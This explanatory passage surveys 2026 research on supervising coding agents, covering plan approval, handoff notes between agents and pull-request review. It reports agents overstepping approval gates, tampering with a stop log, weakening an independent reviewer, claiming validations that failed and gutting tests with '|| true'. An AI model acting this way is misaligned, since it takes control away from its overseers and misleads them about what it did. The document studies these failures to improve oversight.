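Part of the problem is that a plan in a chat window is long and confidently written, so guesses look the same as facts. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an editor extension that separates the two. It lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, the sources the agent couldn't reach, the decisions with their rejected alternatives, and a check for every phase. It collapses the detail that only the agent needs. In the billing plan, Waypoint would show "adding a column affects nothing else" as an assumption without evidence, and the finance engineer could reject it with a click.

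Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes in plan mode. With Waypoint, the developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in plan mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7.

Agents then implemented all 32 plans unsupervised. The researchers traced the developers' own requests from the accepted plans into the results and found that the agents had followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with plan mode. Most of the requests missed in plan mode were tests or final checks that the agent had agreed to but never carried out. The longer review may not explain the difference, since Waypoint also instructs the agent to work through the checks as it writes the code. The extra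 ten minutes didn't measurably improve the developers' scores on a short quiz about the plan and the code.

All 32 results passed the researchers' tests for the requested features. One came from an agent that had stopped after the server code, without making the web and mobile changes listed in its plan. The tests didn't cover those parts, so only comparing the plan with the diff would have exposed the gap. This is a good reason to keep the approved plan where the pull request's reviewer can find it.

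### Nine features behind a series of gates

Abdo and Brom, of the Federal Institute of Brasília, published a much longer record of approved plans in November 2026. Their workflow for Claude Code has six stages. In the first, the agent interviews the user, one question per message, and writes a *product decision record* that holds a single decision and the alternatives the user rejected. The next three stages produce, in order, a specification with a source for every technical claim, a plan that maps the files and likely side effects, and a task list. The user has to approve each of the four documents in words before the next stage starts. In the fifth stage, agents carry out the tasks, and in the sixth, the main agent archives the documents and proposes lessons for future work.

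An orchestrator runs the stages using two kinds of subagent, a reviewer and an executor. The reviewer checks each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. It has read-only tools, so it can't alter what it reviews. The executor receives one task and a standard paragraph that limits it to the files in that task. If it finds another problem, it must record it without fixing it.

After each block of tasks, the orchestrator lists the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder and compares the list with one made at the start of the round. If a file that no task declared has changed, the round must stop. Apart from the reviewer's read-only tools, nearly all of these controls are instructions, which a model can fail to follow.

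The study covers nine features in seven projects, including a Fortran solver, a video-analysis program, two book revisions and the paper itself. The agents completed 288 of the 581 listed tasks. All but two of the unfinished tasks were for the books, and the agents completed every task for five of the nine features.

The reviewer's first review reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of the 20 documents for which reports survive, including every specification and every task list. The most common were technical claims without proof, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and checks that nobody could run as written. Abdo and Brom didn't establish how many of these were real defects. The reviewer gave a clean report only 5 times in 111, although its instructions described that as the usual answer, so it may have reported defects too readily. The three most common problems are still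 sensible things to look for in a plan.

The executor mostly stayed within its file lists. The file comparison caught one undeclared change, which was some cache files left in the output folder by a syntax check the executor had run unprompted. The executor also broke other rules, for example by restructuring code it hadn't been asked to touch.

The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a cloud-storage program syncing the folder, and three from the orchestrator itself, which had changed files during the round at the authors' request or with their permission. One came from a verification command that had rebuilt some files, and one from the executor's cache files. The rule required a stop every time, but the check stopped only four rounds, three because of the cloud-storage program and one because of the cache files. Of the other seven rounds, two stopped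 anyway because a task had failed its test, one paused after the orchestrator had deleted the stray files without asking, and four continued.

In one of those four, the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later it ran a script to change the entry to "yes, continued", but the script edited the wrong row, so the original entry remained. Four minutes later the orchestrator checked the next block of tasks without hearing from the authors.

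The orchestrator was the weak point because it handed out the tasks, compared the files, wrote the log and decided whether the log required a stop. No other agent or program repeated the comparison, so a lenient reading went into the log unchecked. The figure of 11 therefore counts only what the orchestrator flagged. Abdo and Brom's analysis of all 247 entries found more undeclared changes in entries the orchestrator had marked as clean. At least three times, the orchestrator had also made a new file list after a change outside any task, so later checks accepted the change as normal.

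The orchestrator also weakened the reviewer's independence. The reviewer was supposed to see only the document and its sources, but 39 of the 81 surviving prompts to the reviewer contained the orchestrator's commentary, such as claims to have already fixed earlier defects.

Some of these decisions were individually reasonable. A temporary file from a sync program is a poor reason to halt a project, and a person would probably have let it pass too. But if the agent doing the work can decide that a stop rule doesn't apply, the team can't rely on the rule when it matters. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the check and enforce the stop, although they haven't tried it.

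They designed the workflow, were its only users and studied their own projects. They ran no comparable work without the controls, so the executor might have stayed within its files even without a list. Claude Code did the analysis under their direction, using logs it had written itself. These limits weaken the study's favorable findings more than its unfavorable ones, since the designers of a workflow have little reason to exaggerate its failures.

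### A reply that the orchestrator took as consent

The clearest failure of an approval gate in the study happened during one of the book revisions. The orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They answered with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", which chose neither option. The orchestrator took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to a task list the authors had already approved.

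The reviewer audited the new tasks and reported that nobody had approved them and that one left a decision to the executor. It rated the finding as serious, one level below blocking, and the workflow's rules require such findings to go to the user. Instead, the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes, without getting a second review or telling the authors. When the authors saw the new figures, they objected and ordered the orchestrator to restore the old ones. That reversal led to the stop that the orchestrator tried to rewrite.

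The same thing could easily happen with the billing form. An orchestrator asks, "Should the number appear on invoices only, or on credit notes too?" A manager replies, "Yes, do the customer documents." The safe response is for the orchestrator to treat this as no answer and ask again, spelling out each option so that the manager has to name one.

Tying the approval to a version of the task list would also help, much as an approval on GitHub applies to a specific revision of the code. Any new task would then return the list to "unapproved" until a person had read it. The workflow had no rule for amending a task list during a round, so the orchestrator had to improvise one. Someone checking the records afterwards can find unapproved tasks by comparing the approved version of the list with the tasks that agents carried out.

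### Skipped steps in other agents

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from beyond one pair of users. Explyt, which makes a coding assistant, built this benchmark from 16 Java scenarios, many of which require the agent to pause for approval between steps. Each scenario runs twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an impatient one, and a language model then reviews the full transcript.

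The paper prints one complete report, on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Of its 32 reviews of behavioural failures, 11 noted poor workflow discipline, including skipped step gates and edits before the user had approved the plan. In 13 reviews, the agent claimed validation that the evidence didn't support, such as reporting clean checks after some had failed. A separate set of reviews, on whether the agent followed instructions, found skipped or merged steps, early edits or missed stopping points in at least 15 of the 32 runs, so the count depends a good deal on what the judge is looking for.

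Skipping approval gates may look like good performance. In a comparison of two DeepSeek models, V4 Flash ignored the required pauses more often than V4 Pro and got more work done in the time allowed. Both passed the benchmark's objective checks in 28 runs. A team that counts only finished tasks and passing tests would have no reason to prefer V4 Pro, which waited for approval more reliably.

The 32 reviews describe one model, which ranked twelfth of the 17 configurations on the benchmark's leaderboard. Podivilov and colleagues haven't published a study of how well their judge agrees with human reviewers. But even the leading configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 75 out of 100 for following instructions. A team can check its own transcripts for the same fault by comparing when the agent made its first edit with when a person approved the plan.

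## Passing unfinished work from one agent to another

An approved plan records what a change should do, but not how far an agent has got with it. Agents often stop partway, for example when a session reaches its time limit or fills the model's *context window*, the amount of text the model can take in at once. An orchestrator may also give the rest of a task to another subagent, or a developer may switch to a cheaper or stronger model halfway through.

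The second agent receives the files as the first one left them. Suppose the session working on the purchase-order field ends just after the first agent has changed how the form handles spaces. The second agent can read the new line of code, but it can't tell from the files that the first agent wrote it because a test had failed, had already tried and abandoned trimming the number in the database, and never ran the tax-export test. The second agent may try the database change again, or assume that all the tests pass.

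*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) is named for the extra effort a successor agent spends rediscovering what its predecessor had already learned. A team that counts only finished tasks won't notice this debt, because a capable successor can repeat an hour of work and still deliver a correct change.

The debt can arise even when the agent stays the same. *Switch-SWE* (2026) had seven coding agents return to their own unfinished tasks after working on other tasks from the same repository. They lost 6 to 15 percentage points compared with matched runs, and they repeatedly mixed up the tasks' requirements and lost track of their own progress.

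### Interrupting 75 tasks

KC and Budathoki took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an agent a real GitHub issue and checks its fix with tests the agent can't see. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, started every task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code and again after the first test or build result that followed an edit. In 31 tasks, the model also edited the code after a failed test, and they interrupted it after the first such edit. This gave 181 handoffs.

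At each handoff they froze the files and gave a successor the original task with one of four kinds of handoff:

- *Files only*: no history at all.
- *Full trace*: the log of the predecessor's commands, edits, outputs and messages.
- *Summary*: an account of the work in free prose.
- *Structured note*: a short record under fixed headings.

The successors were Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2, for a total of 2,172 runs. The researchers measured effort in *events*, each being one action by the model or one result from a tool. They also counted *prompt tokens*, the word fragments the model read over the whole run. The results when Qwen took over from Qwen were as follows.

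| Handoff | Median events | Median prompt tokens | Tasks solved | Median length of first prompt, all successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% | 7,200 characters |
| Full trace | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% | 87,000 characters |
| Summary | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% | 9,800 characters |
| Structured note | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% | 10,000 characters |

The other successors also needed fewer events. Gemma's median fell from 49 with files only to 21 with the trace and 39 with the structured note. Devstral's fell from 175 to 73 with the trace and 125 with the note. The researchers did most runs only once, but when they repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each, the savings were similar.

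### Why success rose less than effort fell

An agent that takes over without notes can often recover what it needs by rereading the changed files and rerunning the tests. This takes extra work but may lead to the same fix. If a bug is too hard for the model, even good notes on the first attempt may not help much.

The results also depend on the mix of handoffs. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the predecessor had already solved the task, so the successor only had to leave the solution intact. With files only, Qwen finished with 84 correct results, 54 of them from these handoffs. Structured notes raised the total to 92. Of the net gain of eight, only three came from the 110 handoffs where the work was still incomplete. Four came from leaving a finished solution intact, and one came from repairing something the predecessor had broken.

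Devstral gained more, going from 34.3% to 44.8% with structured notes and 49.2% with the full trace. Again, more than half of the gain from structured notes came from Devstral no longer spoiling finished work. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains from either kind of note were small enough to be due to chance.

Takeover was hardest after a failed test and an attempted repair. Given only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events at these points and solved 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 101 events and 49.3% after a first edit. Tasks on which the predecessor had already failed a test were probably harder to begin with, which would explain part of this difference. The successor also can't tell from the files which test failed or whether the latest edit was meant to fix it. Providing the full trace raised the success rate to 48.4%, though with 31 handoffs this amounts to four more tasks.

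### A full trace or a short note

All three successors had the fewest events when they received the full trace. It contains the exact commands and errors, so nobody has to guess in advance which of them will matter. But the longest first prompt with a trace was 471,000 characters long, even though the tasks took a few hours at most. A trace also includes every dead end, so the successor has to work out which parts still apply.

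A note of a few thousand characters is easier for agents and people to read than a full trace, but it can omit a detail the next agent needs. In one task on Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the agent given the full trace succeeded. In another, only the agent given the structured note succeeded, because the note named the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the fix. In a third task, on the testing tool pytest, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed. The agent given that note failed, while those given the trace and the summary succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may have affected the outcomes.

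If the receiving agent can only be given a short text, that text should draw on the whole history of the work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared an organised record of the work with an equally long excerpt from the end of the transcript. All six models tested located the relevant code better with the organised record. In a separate set of synthetic tasks, which required models to report on the state of coding work but not to edit files, GPT-5.4 met every requirement 44.7% of the time with the recent transcript, 52.1% with the organised record and 57.9% with the full history.

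A team can write a note and still keep the trace. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores the complete log of a session outside the model's context, where an agent can fetch the events it needs. Anthropic's reason is that it's difficult to know which details later steps will need.

Keeping the log matters more when a job passes through many sessions. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested chains of eight agents in small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a 300-character note for the next. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with its full history learned in four. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. When each writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest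 losses. Telling the writers to keep a structured ledger of confirmed and open points made little difference.

Coding differs from these games because the files preserve much of what an agent has done, but the same remedy is easy to apply. If adding the purchase-order field takes four sessions, whoever writes the third handoff note should work from the logs of all three sessions so far, not just append a paragraph to the second note.

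### When a stronger or weaker model takes over

KC and Budathoki used small open models, a single OpenHands-style agent runtime and clearly specified benchmark tasks. They expect their results on effort to carry over to other runtimes. A larger experiment with stronger models suggests that the best handoff depends on which agent takes over from which.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two pairs of commercial models, each with a cheaper and a stronger model. They tried seven switch points, the latest at the first model's median number of steps per run, and counted only tasks that the first model hadn't finished by then. The table gives the average share of these tasks solved. The last row shows how the second model did working alone from the start.

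| What the successor received | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Predecessor's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| No handoff | 79.2% | 83.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |

The stronger models, Opus and Sol, did better without the weaker model's history, and better still without its files. When Opus continued from Haiku's full trace, the average cost was $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus solved more tasks and cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's run.

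The weaker models benefited from the stronger model's history. Without that history, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary, and Luna took twice as many. This increase closely resembles handoff debt.

The way the trace was presented may explain part of the harm to the stronger models. Ganz and colleagues gave Opus Haiku's trace without saying that another model had written it, so Opus continued the reasoning as if it were its own. KC and Budathoki labelled their traces as the work of a previous agent. Neither study tested the effect of the label.

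In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put the history in a log file that the successor could search, instead of in its prompt. When Kimi K3 took over from the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B about a third of the way through a set of long coding tasks, the log file raised its success rate from 47.8% to 62.0% and cut the cost by more than 40%. When Qwen took over from Kimi, it did better with the history in its prompt (69.9%) than in a log file (56.6%), so the smaller model seems to need the stronger one's reasoning in its prompt.

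The same study looked at when a stronger model can safely hand over. Three signs recurred in successful handoffs: a substantial part of the work existed, the agent had run or tested it, and the remaining problem was narrow. A failed test could count as progress if it showed where the fault was. When the researchers told each model to hand over once it saw these signs, Kimi K3 never did so in 113 tasks, and GLM-5.3 did so in six. The researchers therefore trained a separate detector to make the decision.

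An agent's session history can also keep it working on the wrong problem. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol session that resumed after eight hours and spent nearly all of the next hour's comparisons on syntax highlighting, although only one of its 173 failing tests involved highlighting. Fresh sessions that started from the same code checked many more features and passed additional tests within half an hour. This was a single resumed run, and on two other tasks the continuing session kept improving.

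Specific findings are probably the safest thing to pass on. In *Stratum* (Sehgal and Panahandeh, 2026), fresh agents given another model's notes on a bug found the file responsible in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for agents that had only a search tool.

### A structured note for the billing form

KC and Budathoki's structured note has 14 fields. A program fills in the first seven from the files and logs, and a model writes the other seven. The note below is for the purchase-order session that ended after a failed test.

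| Field | Filled in by | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Repository change state | Program | Uncommitted changes to source files |
| Changed source files | Program | Billing form, billing tests, one new migration |
| Other files left behind | Program | `po_debug.txt` |
| Test outcome since the latest edit | Program | None: no tests have run since the form changed |
| Latest test command | Program | `pytest tests/test_billing.py` |
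| Latest test evidence | Program | Trailing-space test failed: expected `PO-1047`, got `PO-1047` plus a space |
| Continuation state | Program | Unfinished |
| Understanding of the problem | Model | Invoices need an optional purchase-order number of up to 20 characters, without spaces at either end |
| Work completed | Model | Added the column, the form field and four tests; haven't started the invoice template |
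| Evidence observed | Model | Tests for a blank field, 20 characters and 21 characters passed before the latest edit |
| Failures observed | Model | Trimming in the database made the blank-field test fail, so I removed it and changed the form instead |
| Remaining uncertainty | Model | Whether the form now trims correctly; whether the tax export tolerates the new column |
| Rollback notes | Model | Reverse the migration before deleting its file |
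| Recommended next action | Model | Rerun the billing tests, then run the tax-export test |

The fourth field keeps the next agent from relying on outdated test results. Three of the four new tests passed, but on an earlier version of the form, so those results are weak evidence about the current one. A free-form summary could easily shorten this to "most tests pass".

Teams on larger projects use similar records but don't compare formats. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes an experiment at Cursor in which hundreds of agents at a time built a web browser, making about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak. Each worker agent sent its planner one handoff describing the work done, its concerns and findings, and any departure from the task.

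*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) covers eight months of work on one research codebase, almost all of it done through Claude Code. Whenever its history has been summarized, the agent starts by reading a short note on where to resume. The system also recorded 186 dead ends so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them. The operator kept only 47 of them after review, so an automatic record needs someone to prune it.

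How often a team needs such notes also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic used to start a fresh agent at that point with a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the company stopped doing this and let a single session run with automatic summaries.

### Checking the note before relying on it

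An agent can misread its own results and pass the mistake to the next agent in its handoff note. Agents also overstate what they have validated. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), four of ten claimed fixes failed a mechanical check. KC and Budathoki found that some successors trusted a predecessor's wrong diagnosis and kept following it instead of looking at the code again.

Mistakes about permission can do more damage. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had small open models write summaries partway through simulated office and coding tasks, then checked the summaries against a record of what the agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that didn't exist. False approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3% respectively.

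In one case, a simulated colleague had approved a renaming and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still listed the approval. The successor agent went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced that sentence of the summary with neutral filler. Across 120 runs with false approvals, the same edit cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. The effect was weaker in a later set, where they fell from 17 to 11 out of 48.

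The successor agents in Chu's study saw only the summary, not the original request, so they had little to check the summary against. KC and Budathoki gave every successor the full original task and told it to take the requirements from there. They described the notes as history rather than "ground truth" and told the successor to verify important claims against the files.

The successor on the billing form should first read the approved task and check the changed files against the permitted list. The form, the tests and one migration are all permitted, but a change to the tax export would be a reason to stop, even if the note explained why it was necessary. The successor should then rerun the billing tests, since the last results predate the latest edit, and run the tax-export test for the first time. If the tax-export test fails, the task requires the agent to stop and ask, even if the note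 recommends a different next step.

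## Reviewing a pull request that an agent wrote

Once the tests for the purchase-order field pass, the agent opens a pull request. The finance engineer who reviews it can see the diff and the check results, but she wasn't there for the decisions behind them. How much she can usefully do in a short review depends on what she gets from the author, the person who asked for the change and ran the agent.

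### What the author should supply

A reviewer needs to know what the change is for, what evidence there is that it works, how big it is, and who or what wrote it. For the billing form, the description might read:

> This pull request prints a customer's purchase-order number on their invoices. The approved task is attached. All the billing tests and the tax-export test pass on the latest commit, and the trailing-space test fails on the form from before the fix. The pull request changes four files, all on the approved list, including one migration that adds a column. Claude Code wrote the code and the tests. I have read the whole diff and tried the form by hand. Is 20 characters enough for every customer?

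If the author can't supply this, the reviewer can reasonably send the pull request back. GitHub recommends asking for a smaller pull request when the reviewer can't state the original's purpose in one sentence, when the original touches more than five unrelated files, or when it has no plan or description. Another warning sign is a pull request that fails its checks and changes only test files.

Where AI use is normal, disclosing it probably does a pull request's author little harm, and it alerts the reviewer that perhaps nobody has thought through every line. In an experiment reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), engineers rated code after being told different things about who had written it. The supposed author's seniority affected the ratings, but disclosing AI use did not. Authors still have some reason to worry that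 disclosure will count against them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, of whom 52.7% reported high initial trust in pull requests written by people and 15.5% in those written by AI.

The description also has to match the diff. According to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), the most common mismatch is a description that mentions a change the diff doesn't contain. This can easily happen when an agent plans to update the invoice template but runs out of time.

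### Descriptions, submitters and merges

Most of the research on how agents' pull requests fare uses one dataset, AIDev, which contains 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents. It also includes comments, reviews and commits for the 33,596 of them that come from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The studies below that use AIDev therefore don't independently confirm one another, and they describe the agents of 2025.

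Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, counted features such as headings, lists and polite phrases in pull request descriptions. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. It also had the highest merge rate, at 82.6%, and the median time for its pull requests to be merged or closed was 0.02 hours. Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code blocks. Its merge rate was 43.0% and its median time was 13 hours.

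The paper associates structured descriptions with faster reviews, but notes that simpler changes or better code could explain the link. A strong effect from the description is unlikely, because the median review time for Codex's pull requests is a little over a minute, which is hardly enough to read a description and a diff. The developers had probably either looked at the code before opening the pull request or decided not to look at it.

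In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) used 64 features in statistical models that predicted whether a pull request would be merged, and measured how much explanatory power each model lost when they removed each group of features. For agents' pull requests, features describing the submitter accounted for 76% of the total, and features describing the description's text for about 0.4%.

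The strongest single predictor of a merge was whether the submitter also merged the pull request. This was true of 77.5% of the agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6% of those written by people. For agents' pull requests, it was associated with a 5,419-fold increase in the odds of a merge, though part of this effect may be circular, since only a merged pull request has someone who merged it. Chung and Hassan found only 54 merges by bot accounts in a similar sample, so most of these submitters were presumably developers merging what an agent had written under their login. Someone else may have approved the change before they merged it.

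Each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for people's pull requests but 2.8% lower odds for agents'. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that a long discussion of an agent's work may reflect how much correction it needs.

A clear pull request description is worth writing because the reviewer can use it to check the code, though there isn't much evidence that it helps get the code merged.

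### What automated tests settle

Tests show whether the code behaves as expected in the cases somebody thought to test. For the purchase-order field, they can show that the form accepts 20 characters and rejects 21, but not that 20 was the right limit.

Passing tests are even weaker evidence that the code works if the agent has changed the tests to suit the code. An agent that can't get a test to pass may delete it, mark it as skipped, or add `|| true` to the command, which makes a failed run count as a success. GitHub therefore advises reviewers to look at test and build settings before application code. Reviewers should block the pull request until the author justifies any removed test, lower coverage threshold, or new condition on when a check runs.

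The reviewer should also ask for a new test that fails on the old code. She can check this by adding only the trailing-space test to the version from before the fix and running that test. If it passes there, it doesn't detect the problem, and passing on the new version is no evidence of a fix.

Even genuine tests miss some problems. GitHub's examples include a missing permission check in code that no test runs. Agents also tend to write new helper functions when the repository already has equivalent ones. The agent on the billing form might write a second function for trimming spaces, and every test would still pass. The team would then have to maintain both, and a later agent could copy either.

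### What a reviewing agent reads

A reviewing agent can look for some of these problems before a person opens the diff. Anthropic launched one in March 2026 and was already running it on nearly every pull request, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a system in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks the suspected bugs against how the code actually behaves and discards false alarms. The system then ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines.

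The agents also read two instruction files from the repository. `CLAUDE.md` holds general guidance for Claude on the project, and `REVIEW.md` holds rules for reviews only, such as "new API routes must have an integration test". The billing company could add a rule to `REVIEW.md` that every new database column must be checked against the tax export, which would make the finance engineer's knowledge available to the agents.

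Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the review tool. The tool reported findings on 84% of pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 each. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem.

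Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is a good sign, but the true error rate may be higher, because an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. The figures also don't measure how many bugs the tool missed. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

Anthropic's reviewer can comment on a pull request but can't block a merge, because its check always ends with a "neutral" result. A team that wants to block merges can have its own software read the number of serious findings and refuse the merge if there are any. That software also has to handle missing reviews. Anthropic gives a review that fails or times out the same neutral result, and it skips reviews once a team reaches its spending cap, so software that checks only for serious findings could allow a merge without a completed review.

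Every pull request at OpenAI goes through an AI security scan and can't be merged if the scan flags it. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads the company's Codex team, described this practice on The Pragmatic Engineer podcast in September 2026, as 龙玥 reports in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. Sottiaux calls OpenAI's review models superhuman at finding both logical errors and security flaws, though he gives no error rates. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes general and security reviews that teams outside the company can request in a comment or run automatically.

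Reviewing agents look less capable in independent tests. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code and tended to trust the pull request's description, so an agent that writes a wrong description can mislead the reviewing agent.

AI reviewers did far worse on the instruction files that guide agents. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) had three AI products review several hundred pull requests that changed such files, and they raised only 3% to 4% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. The measure was strict, since the AI had to raise the same concern in the same direction, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A person should read every change to `CLAUDE.md` or `REVIEW.md`, especially since these files affect later reviews.

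It's also safer to keep the reviewing agent from editing the code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs, Claude Fable in 80% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 100%. In five runs, Fable deleted the feature. When the agents received a report from a separate checking program that had found nothing to fix, they left the code alone every time.

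### What a person has to decide

GitHub suggests an order for a ten-minute review. The right-hand column applies it to the purchase-order field.

| Minutes | Step | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Look at the file list and decide how closely to read | Only four files, but one changes the database |
| 2–3 | Check for weakened tests or build settings | The agent added four tests and removed none |
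| 3–5 | Search for new helpers that duplicate old ones | The repository already has a function that trims spaces |
| 5–8 | Trace the most important path from input to output | Follow a number from the form, through the database, to the invoice |
| 8–9 | Check how the code handles untrusted input | Customers supply the number, so it could contain anything |
| 9–10 | Ask for missing evidence | How would we reverse the migration? |

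The reviewing agent can help with most of these steps. It can't decide whether the company wants the change, whether the plan was right about credit notes, or whether a wrong invoice would be worse than a week's delay. It may not even have the relevant facts, such as that the tax export once broke, if nobody has written them down.

Sottiaux similarly expects machines to take over checking for correctness and security. He thinks people should discuss what a change is for and whether it's worth making, ideally before anyone writes code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews at a large software company, describes reviewers already shifting their attention to intent and design as AI takes on the lower-level checks.

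Reading the code can still be worthwhile after handing over those checks. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who develop software with AI, only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every generated line before running it. Those who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often, with a correlation of -0.53. The answers are self-reported, however, and more experienced developers also read more carefully, so experience may explain part of the correlation.

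### How much review takes place

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to count who left review comments on agents' pull requests.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all 33,596 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

The first two rows add up to 28,246 pull requests, or 84.1%, without a recorded human review. (The paper's text puts mixed reviews at 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests, but its own table gives the correct figure, 31.09%.)

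Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 84.1% may include changes that people checked. A reviewer might have read every line and approved the pull request without writing anything, a developer might have read the diff in the agent's own window before opening the pull request, or two colleagues might have discussed the change on a call.

The record can also overstate human review. A comment such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") or "thanks" counted as human review, and 28% of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent. A person wrote something on the remaining 15.9% of pull requests, but it may have been a single word.

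Agents' pull requests don't seem to be unusual in lacking records of human review. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 69.9% of agents' and 69.2% of people's had no recorded human review. But among pull requests that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 25.2% of those written by people and 8.1% of those written by agents.

Final outcomes are also hard to interpret. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 717 closed pull requests by hand, 364 merged and 353 rejected. Two people classified each one from its comments, check results and commits.

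Of the 353 rejections, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, such as code that failed its tests. Another 31.2% had to do with workflow: somebody had already fixed the problem, the pull request was only a test, or it had gone inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason, often because someone had closed the pull request without a comment. Agent failures made up 53% of the rejections with a visible reason. Their share of all rejections could be higher than 35.7%, since it is unknown how many of the unexplained rejections were also the agent's fault.

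In 79.1% of the merged pull requests, there was no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. The agent acted on reviewers' feedback in 7.7%, and reviewers added their own commits in another 7.7%. The fixes mostly addressed missing tests, build settings and local conventions. A team that judges an agent by its merge rate would credit it with the reviewers' work and blame it for duplicate requests. The team would learn more if whoever closed a pull request had to choose a reason from a short list.

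In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found that 45.2% of the 281 pull requests with comments only from review agents were merged, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. They attribute part of the gap to useless comments by the agents. They searched the comments on 98 rejected pull requests for words that suggest a serious problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words.

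This is weak evidence that the comments caused the rejections. A keyword search can miss a useful comment, and the study didn't apply the same test to pull requests that merged, whose comments may have been just as noisy. Maintainers are also more likely to comment on a change they want, so a pull request may have no human comments because they weren't interested in it from the start. The study includes the caveat that correlation doesn't establish cause.

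*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, in which agent involvement was sometimes associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

Companies report more human review than the public data shows. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. In it, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before a merge, while 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

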